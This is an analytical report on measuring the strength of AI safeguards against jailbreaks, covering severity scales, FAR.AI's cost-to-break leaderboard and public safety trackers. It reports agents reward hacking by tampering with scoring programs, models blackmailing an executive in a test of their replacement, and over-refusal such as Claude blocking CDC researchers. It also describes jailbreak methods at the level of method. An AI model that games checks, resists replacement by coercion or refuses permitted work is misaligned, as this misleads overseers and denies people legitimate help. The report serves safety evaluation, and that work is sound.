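CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after the change, and according to Anthropic its researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, so this is useful support, although it comes through Anthropic. It also concerns how hard the safeguards are to break, and so does not confirm that weaker models can match the outputs in Amazon's report. (A month later Fable 5 did well in FAR.AI's comparison of four models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).)

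The think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written while Fable 5 was still offline, called the severity of the jailbreak "contested". It also reports, citing Fable 5's model card, that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained throughout June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works across a whole domain. The two claims are compatible if the institute's jailbreak worked only on a limited range of requests.

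The same institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, after six hours of work. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, though OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak since. If a jailbreak alone made a model too dangerous to sell, GPT-5.5 would have been at least as strong a candidate for withdrawal.

The government may have cared more about what Fable 5 could do than about this jailbreak. Later in June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety. Those concerns would be a coherent reason for caution, but the evidence for them comes from capability tests, and Amazon's jailbreak adds little to it.

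### What the bypass added

Such a finding should be weighed by marginal uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other sources already give. An attacker gains nothing by getting an exploit from Fable 5 if Haiku 4.5 would have written the same one. On Anthropic's evidence, the outputs in Amazon's report provide almost no marginal uplift, however easily the researchers got them.

A bypass that exposed the model's full hacking ability would be more serious. CAISI's ExploitBench scores give a rough idea of how much it would help an attacker, using the earlier Mythos Preview as a stand-in for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview scored 16.5 points above GPT-5.5, so that would be the gain for an attacker who could already use GPT-5.5 without its filters. An ordinary criminal can't do that, and would gain 35.8 points over GLM-5.2, which anyone can download.

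GLM-5.2 came out four days after the government's order, so the second comparison could not have been made on the day of the withdrawal. Choosing a baseline is also a general problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, called the choice an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

A single score also leaves out much of what an attacker gains. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking which obstacle a model removes and how much it changes an attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment and required expertise. It also recommends asking whether the same ability helps defenders, which was central to Moussouris's argument.

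Marginal uplift can also miss a problem that Wallace and colleagues saw in judging open-weight releases, which is that each model can add little to the danger from the others while the total danger grows. The fact that other models can do the same things is a good answer to the claim that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals, but it does little to rebut the claim that all of them are too dangerous.

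### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it proposed that companies grade jailbreaks on a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the first draft on 3 July. The draft covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

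The level depends on four scores. The table applies the criteria to Amazon's bypass, using the public accounts of it.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking an attacker further beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | Working on more kinds of target and attack | Several flaws, with one exploit |
| Ease of weaponization | Needing less skill and effort to turn into an attack | Simple request, then manual steps |
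| Discoverability | Being easier for attackers to obtain | In the news by 15 June |

The scores are added up unless capability gain is zero, in which case the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Amazon's bypass would score well on discoverability and perhaps on ease, but by Anthropic's tests its capability gain is zero, so neither score would count. If the National Security Agency's methods exposed abilities that weaker models lack, the same scale would rate them higher. The dispute between Anthropic and the government is therefore largely about the capability gain score, and the public evidence for that score comes from Anthropic.

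Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how the baseline for scoring jailbreaks changes over time. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, so a severity level needs a date.

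Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in common software, but they may not lower it. This limits a company's ability to understate a finding, but not at the most important step, because a company that scores capability gain at zero never reaches the rest of the calculation. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI's chief, Gleave, and others, argues that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to fix them.

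CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do the grading instead. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. The public record on Fable 5 lacks that comparison. CNAS's four criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but one of them, depth, is new. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for one message, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. It seems worth adding because a serious cyberattack takes many steps.

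The security program 0DIN scores jailbreaks in nearly the opposite way. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases up to four of ten points on how many models and vendors a technique affects. An attack that gets the same answer from every model therefore scores higher, whereas on Anthropic's scale its capability gain is lower because the answer is available elsewhere. 0DIN's approach is useful for deciding which technique the industry should fix first, but not which model is the most dangerous.

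In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. The forum's members include companies whose models the system would grade, so Gleave's complaint would still apply unless outsiders did the scoring.

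### Rankings that count severity

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight. Suppose that 100 attacks on each of two hypothetical models, P and Q, produce 30 successes at CJS-0 and 10 at CJS-1 for P, and one at CJS-1 and one at CJS-3 for Q. P's success rate is 40% and Q's is 2%, so P is 20 times worse by this measure.

If a CJS-1 success counts as 1 and each level is five times as serious as the one below, P scores 10 and Q scores 26. If each level is three times as serious, the two models tie at 10. If it is only twice as serious, P is worse. Anthropic's draft uses "several times" without giving a number, so two people could apply it to the same results and rank the models differently.

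Grading failures by severity would have changed the early rankings a great deal. Anthropic itself saw no direct national security capabilities in DeepSeek-R1, so most of the model's failures in Cisco's test would probably have been graded low or zero. A highly capable model can rank as the most dangerous on such a scale because of a single serious jailbreak, while a weaker model is very unlikely to rank first.

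Grading would also correct a bias against strict models. Fable 5 refused to review some code, although Anthropic says other public models would search that code for the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Getting one of those requests past the classifiers counts as a jailbreak of Fable 5, but not of a model that would have answered it anyway. Models with stricter filters may therefore have a larger share of harmless jailbreaks.

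Reported jailbreaks are still a bad basis for ranking models, even with severity grades. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release, and most models get far less attention. Gleave and his co-authors write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete way to report jailbreaks, so counting reports would make those two companies look worse because they collect them. Grading is more useful when one team tests every model the same way.

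## July 2026: ranking models by the cost of breaking their safeguards

On 29 July 2026 FAR.AI published the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. One team ran the same attacks on every model, which avoids most of the problems with comparing rates from different studies. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was the cheapest to break, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

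### How FAR.AI built and ran the attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Few of these work alone, so a program combined them into complete attacks. It drew 1,000 at random from more than 100 million possible combinations. An experienced tester specified another 500, favoring techniques that tend to work.

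The 360 harmful requests cover five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information that has little use except to do harm, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose.

FAR.AI tested in three rounds because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. An attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first round, so the early rounds probably ruled out few universal attacks. With such a high threshold, a few lucky responses can't make an attack universal, whereas repeated attempts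 easily inflate a rate that counts any success.

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July, after Fable 5 returned from its June withdrawal. It accessed all four through their providers' interfaces, with whatever filters the providers applied. It ran the first round with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort and the other two at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in effort can't explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up better.

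| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated) |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of random attacks. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Expert-guided attacks were also more likely to work in several domains. Both methods exposed the same weak domains, so the expert mostly got better results from weaknesses that a cheap random search could already find.

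FAR.AI also tested three earlier models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, which suggests that the result for Anthropic and OpenAI is not a fluke of a single release.

### Biology and the two versions of Grok

Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology, where the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten to none. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall.

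Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology, most likely because their providers filtered the requests. FAR.AI repeatedly sent each model the 360 requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's interface rejected them before the model wrote anything. Google's interface rejected at least 97% of the biology requests and SpaceXAI's at least 80%. In the radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber categories, Google's rejected none and SpaceXAI's at most 8.3%.

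In an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave offered two explanations for the difference. Companies started with biology, so they have had longer to work on it. Filters can also separate dangerous from harmless questions more cleanly in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. He thought that chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats had probably never been a top priority at some companies. If so, Google and SpaceXAI may already know how to fix much of what FAR.AI found.

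Anthropic's interface rejected every plain request in all five domains. Fable 5's result may therefore be largely due to its filters, and it gives little information about how the underlying model would behave without them. OpenAI's interface rejected most biology and cyber requests but few in the other three domains, so GPT-5.6 Sol itself must have refused many requests in those three.

Broad filters also block harmless questions. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and passed him to the less capable Opus. FAR.AI did not measure how often services refuse harmless questions, so a service that rejected everything would tie for first place on its leaderboard.

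### Checking the judge

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored each response on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and how much of a list of expected harmful content it contained. A response had to pass all three tests to count as a success.

Five FAR.AI staff members checked the judge by labeling 600 responses by hand. Where they disagreed with the judge, reviewers looked at the response again without knowing either verdict. The judge agreed with the final labels 89% of the time.

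| Model | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | no successes to miss |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | no successes to miss |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The judge's error rates for Gemini and Grok are close, so it probably didn't favor either model. The second review covered only the disagreements, so it could only make the judge look better, but it lowered the overall share of missed successes modestly, from 28.5% to 23.6%.

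FAR.AI's check of the judge did not include responses from Grok 4.5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also could not estimate how many successful attacks the judge would miss on a Claude or GPT model, because people found no successful attacks in the 200 responses they labeled from two earlier models, one from each family. This is still good evidence that attacks on those two models rarely worked.

Because an attack must score 75% to count as universal, the judge's missed successes can exclude attacks that actually meet that bar. If the judge misses 24% of successes, an attack that works on 90% of requests will score about 69%. The published counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

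The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed 20 of 60 successes. At that rate, even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average, so finding no universal jailbreak there is weaker evidence than it would be in cyber, where the judge missed 11%. The judge may well miss fewer successes when an attack is strong and the answers are explicit, and it recognized ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Together with the high rejection rates, this makes it likely that biology is better guarded, though perhaps not as completely as the absence of universal jailbreaks suggests.

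### How FAR.AI computed the cost

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and several of those found may be variations on one idea. In Appendix B, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what an attacker would spend before finding the first. This imagined attacker takes attacks from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tries the survivors on a total of 103 requests and stops at the first that works on at least 75%. The expected cost is

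$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[\,8 + s\,(103 - 8)\,\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

where *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the share of attacks that survive the eight-request screen, *N* is the number of attacks in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. The last factor, *r*, is 1 if the successful attacks are all distinct and grows as they become more alike.

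Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks survive the screen, and 20 of 1,000 would pass both tests. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker tests 50 attacks, which costs about $44. If the successful attacks are similar enough that *r* is 2, the cost is about $88.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
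| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with some in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which gives a lower cyber cost for Grok of $24, presumably the simple average for that domain. The post also wrongly describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. Grok had no universal jailbreak in biology, and most of the universal jailbreaks that random search found worked in only one domain.

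When no attack in the pool works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace *W* with 3, using the same reasoning that gave a lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 from Cisco's 50 prompts. If a share *q* of all possible attacks worked, the chance of drawing *N* at random and finding none would be

$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 1,000 random attacks, *q* is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 attacks. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives the lower bound on the expected cost.

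The published bound of $14,200 seems too high by this method. Appendix B gives the same figure whether an attacker uses the eight-request screen or skips it and tries every attack on 103 requests. But if almost nothing gets past a model's safeguards, the screen should end nearly every test after eight requests, which would cut the cost to about one-thirteenth and the bound to about $1,100. The simple average also gives a smaller figure. If FAR.AI spent about $5,000 on Fable 5, as it did on Gemini, and found nothing, dividing by 3 gives a bound of about $1,700.

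The bound is also the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two biology results, although the price of an attempt should differ between models. It therefore doesn't show whether Fable 5's or GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards cost more to break.

A bound of $1,100 would still leave both models well ahead of Grok and Gemini, whose median costs over the five domains are $164 and $393. But FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varies "more than a hundredfold" depends on the higher bound. It also compares a simple average for Grok with a formula-based bound for the other two.

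Timm and colleagues changed the main assumptions one at a time. Without the screen, the median cost rises to $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini. With a screen of only three requests, it falls to $122 and $285. The second test took from 21 to 441 requests, depending on how sure the attacker wants to be that an attack is reliable, and the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of requests. The order of the models never changed. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the factor of 3 to 4.6 and reduces the lower bound by about a third.

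### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found combination of the collected techniques should reliably get a frontier model to give practical help with the five kinds of harm. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail this standard, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol pass.

The argument for this standard is that other companies already run defenses that stop these attacks and have described them publicly. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, including input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Gleave said it is hard to stop a jailbroken model from discussing the harmful task in its reasoning, which gives a monitor a good chance to catch it. FAR.AI suggests governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

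Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a model that fails has a weakness its maker could have fixed with known methods, while one that passes has resisted only a fixed set of attacks. Future results may also be harder to interpret because FAR.AI shared the unredacted report with the companies. The companies need it to fix their models, but they could train against the techniques it describes and pass without becoming much more secure against others.

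### What the ranking leaves out

FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific, but not whether they were correct. Timm and colleagues cite the finding by Zhu and colleagues that stronger models lose little ability under jailbreaks, and they argue that the gap between models in the number of jailbreaks is too large for any lost ability to change the order. That argument is convincing for a ranking of safeguards, but a ranking of danger would also need to account for each model's ability. The test used only chat requests, so it gives no evidence about long hacking tasks, where ability matters a great deal.

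Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a related objection. He said that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI's count does give every universal jailbreak the same weight. A severity scale like the Frontier Model Forum's would correct this, but it would improve Gemini's standing only if its jailbroken answers were of little use, and Google offered no evidence of that. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the findings reflected sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

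FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, because they cost more to run and because it wanted to test a minimum. These attacks are the most likely to break the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April took six hours, yet FAR.AI found none in 1,500 attacks about two months later. Even if OpenAI had fixed that jailbreak by then, six hours of an expert's time costs far less than $14,200. That bound therefore applies to someone who uses FAR.AI's tools and searches at random, and a skilled attacker might spend much less.

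The UK institute avoids part of this problem by measuring difficulty in hours of expert work. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's testers eventually broke every system they tried. Breaking safeguards took them about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Within six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, which supports FAR.AI's view that robustness depends mainly on how much work a company puts into it. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert would now need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

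The 75% threshold leaves out narrower attacks. A jailbreak that worked on half of the cyber requests would not count, nor would one that revealed a single crucial step in making a weapon. Gleave thinks people may pay too little attention to such targeted attacks, although having to find a new jailbreak for every question would deter many attackers.

The leaderboard's first edition covers only closed models. Gleave said that FAR.AI tries to break each leading open-weight model as it comes out and has always succeeded within hours. FAR.AI left these models out while it worked out a fair standard for them, and promised to add a section on them. The omission matters because FAR.AI justifies the leaderboard by arguing that attackers will move to the weakest model available. An attacker who finds Grok or Gemini too expensive to break can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI broke in May in about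 15 minutes with a public jailbreak. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of that model to draft the harmful requests for their test.

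## July to December 2026: why the public trackers name different winners

FAR.AI's leaderboard covered only four models. By December 2026 at least three other organizations were scoring many more, and their lists had different models at the top and bottom. The security company F5 had published monthly rankings since autumn 2025. The security company Gray Swan and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis both launched theirs on 1 December.

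### What each tracker counts

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gives each model two scores, and higher is better on both. The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) measures resistance to common jailbreaks and hijacking attacks. The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) measures resistance to multi-step attacks, including attacks on agents.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, with results for 54 models in each category. Another benchmark records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. It also runs competitions in which people win prizes for breaking anonymous models.

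Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines two rates: how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. The index uses four public benchmarks and one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common attacks. The first version covers hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open-weight models without filters, as CAISI does.

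The table shows the best and worst models on three of these lists. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) is the source for the worst CASI score, and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) is the source for the worst cheating score.

| Ranking | Models | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASI, August 2026 | 31 | Claude Fable 5 (98.01) | Grok 4.5 (45.20) |
| Gray Swan's competition, November 2026 | 24 | GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts broke it) | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%) |
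| Gray Swan's cheating benchmark | 20 | GPT-6.2 Astra (cheated in 0.8% of runs) | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) |

Timing explains some of the disagreement. F5 produced its August scores more than three months before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. But F5's two lists from the same day also disagree. The best ARS score in August went to GPT-5.4 Mini, which F5 rates at 16.6% on capability, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. Microsoft's Phi-4, rated at 4.9% on capability, came seventh. Weak models may resist these attacks partly because they can't carry out a long series of instructions, whether the user's or the attacker's.

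Some ARS scores also seem to be old. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a score of exactly 94.57 in eight consecutive monthly tables, from November 2025 to June 2026, so F5 probably carried the number forward. Claude Sonnet 5 led the July list with 98.26 but is missing from August's top ten, where the tenth-place score was 83.09. Either it lost more than 15 points in a month or F5 left it out.

### One attempt or many

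Gray Swan's figures for three models released in November are easier to interpret than most attack success rates because they all measure success on a single attempt. The last column gives the average number of attempts an attacker would need on biology if each had the same chance of success.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Attempts needed, biological |
|---|---|---|---|
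| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 16 |

Astra is about twice as hard to break as Neon on biology, which helps against someone who tries once or twice. For someone who sends 100 attempts, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 95% chance of at least one success against Astra and 99.8% against Neon. These estimates are too high because some requests are much harder to get answered than others, but the gap between the models would still shrink. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

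An "attempt" can mean different things even on one company's website. In the competitions it is one message from a user, while the misuse benchmarks include attacks that take several messages. On the hijacking benchmark, Faisal reports a success rate against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL of "94.3% of 15 attempts". That can't be right as written, since 14 out of 15 is 93.3%. It probably means that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 94.3% of cases, or about 17% per attempt if the chance were constant. Comparing the 94.3% with a rate for one attempt would greatly overstate Nemotron's weakness.

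The average also depends on who is attacking. In what appear to be the totals for the November competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of those messages broke a model. Most participants never broke a model, while the 1,179 who did averaged 133 breaks each. The rate for a skilled attacker is therefore probably well above 2.8%.

### Ranking models by their own conduct

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark measures how often agents cheat when nobody is attacking them. In each of its 25 scenarios, an agent could appear to complete its task by exploiting a loophole, such as tampering with the program that scores its work. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%. The order near the top is uncertain, since Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8% and Gemini 4 Neon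 scored 8.0%, but the gap to Grok 4.7 at 50.9% is too large to be due to chance. Results also depend on the tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks in July cheated. The best-known early ranking of this kind was Anthropic's table of blackmail rates from June 2025. Anthropic gave each model the role of an office agent that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

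### Open-weight models at both ends

According to the headline of *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), open models fared worst on Gray Swan's tracker. F5's August list seems to contradict this, because its CASI top ten included three open-weight models: Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra (fifth, 94.65), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B (sixth, 93.18) and MiniMax M3 (tenth, 89.79).

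Whitehead's article is about how models behave as agents, and CASI measures resistance to attack, so both results could be true. But the headline is too strong even for Gray Swan's cheating benchmark. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more often than all four. The best open-weight model also cheated less often than Google's closed Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as the makers of the open-weight models that did badly, but not Alibaba, so this result is probably not evidence about Qwen.

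Claude Opus 5 is on both lists, and its results show how little one measurement predicts the other. It ranked fourth of 31 on CASI, with a score of 94.68, but cheated in 14.1% of runs, more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

Other open-weight models do badly on CASI. GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 on capability and 24th on CASI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sixth and 28th, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tenth and 22nd. V4-Pro's low CASI rank fits FAR.AI's finding in May that simple attacks got past the model's refusals almost every time. Nvidia is near the top of one list and at the bottom of another, although with two different models. Open models range from fifth to 28th on CASI, so being open-weight is a poor predictor of a model's rank. It predicts much better whether a user can remove the refusals, which CASI doesn't measure.

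Qwen's score needs another caution, because it changed a great deal while the model presumably did not.

| CASI in 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 98.32 | 87.11 | 92.37 | 5th |
| June | 93.63 | 82.93 | 77.58 | 5th |
| July | 92.54 | 82.68 | 81.13 | 6th |
| August | 97.40 | 92.37 | 93.18 | 6th |

All seven models in both the May and June top tens lost points in June, and all six in both the July and August lists gained points in August. The six come from four companies, which are unlikely to have all improved their models in the same month. F5 probably changed the test. It has added new attacks before, as in October 2025, though a change in how it ran the models could have had the same effect. F5's July commentary nevertheless described Qwen and GPT-5.5 as having improved.

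Qwen's place barely moved, so comparisons within one month are more reliable than comparisons between months. (F5's archive also contains at least one mistake. The CASI table for February 2026 is identical to April's, down to the last decimal.)

A high place on CASI also doesn't guarantee a high place in other rankings. F5's July list put Qwen3.5-397B, at 81.13, ahead of GPT-5.5, at 78.47, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 1,500 attacks. This may be because FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. A model that occasionally fails against many different attacks would get a perfect score under that rule but lose points if its results were averaged. The requests differ too, since CASI counts any harmful or policy-violating output, while FAR.AI asked only about weapons and cyberattacks. The two rankings agree about Grok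 4.5, which was also the cheapest model to break in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

The oddest result is from November 2025, when F5 ranked DeepSeek-R1 tenth on CASI with a score of 72.60, ahead of every Google model. In Cisco's earlier test, R1 blocked none of 50 prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro blocked 18. F5 tested newer Gemini models, but reported that they too scored in the 40s or around 50. The order reversed because the two tests used different attacks and prompts.

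### Filters and dates

Test results can depend more on which safeguards are switched on than on which model is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions of one model, including one with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off and others with the full protection customers would get. When asked for help evading biosecurity screening, the fully protected versions always refused, but an early version without classifiers rarely did. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers.

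So GPT-6.2 Astra could have ranked first or close to last on that task three weeks before its release, depending on which version the tester had. Gray Swan's 2.9% for Astra on biology presumably describes the service that customers use. SecureBio's test shows that a hosted service can score well even when the model by itself hardly refuses, which would matter if someone stole the weights.

Providers also change their filters without renaming the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, which it cites as evidence that companies are adjusting their system-level safeguards. Fable 5's CASI score of 98.01 is for the version that returned on 1 July with a retrained safety classifier.

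There are no shared rules for making these choices. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments.

### What over-refusal does to a ranking

Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, is easy to cause because the simplest way to block more of the dangerous questions is to block more questions overall. It can do damage. For example, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

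LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measured refusals on 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that look like research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. The models often refused routine work and failed to refuse hazardous tasks.

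A ranking that counts only successful attacks does not penalize this. Artificial Analysis notes that a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals counted. Its index therefore averages the two rates, giving refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. The table shows the effect on four invented models, with refusals making up two-thirds of the score.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
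|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Strict | 99% | 60% | 86 |
| Balanced | 90% | 95% | 92 |
| Lax | 60% | 100% | 73 |

Ranking the models by refusals alone gives the same order as the rows. On the combined score, the balanced model comes first, the strict model second, and the one that refuses everything last. The strict model would beat the balanced one if refusals counted for more than about 80% of the score. A weight that high might be right for biological weapons, because one helpful answer could do more harm than thousands of unnecessary refusals, but it would be hard to defend for a model that a company uses to answer customers' emails.

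Models with broad filters should do worse on a combined score than on CASI or on a list of jailbreaks. Fable 5 is the most likely example because its classifiers are deliberately broad.

Artificial Analysis limited its first index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes refusals easier to grade but leaves out many hard cases, such as the exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's test. Defenders do such work too, so a tester has to decide whether a refusal would have been correct. Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms in later versions.

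### Two tests that no model passed

Cisco followed up in July 2026 with a test that used biological weapons questions. According to Constantin, its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in five messages or fewer. No model was fully resistant, and success rates reached 88%.

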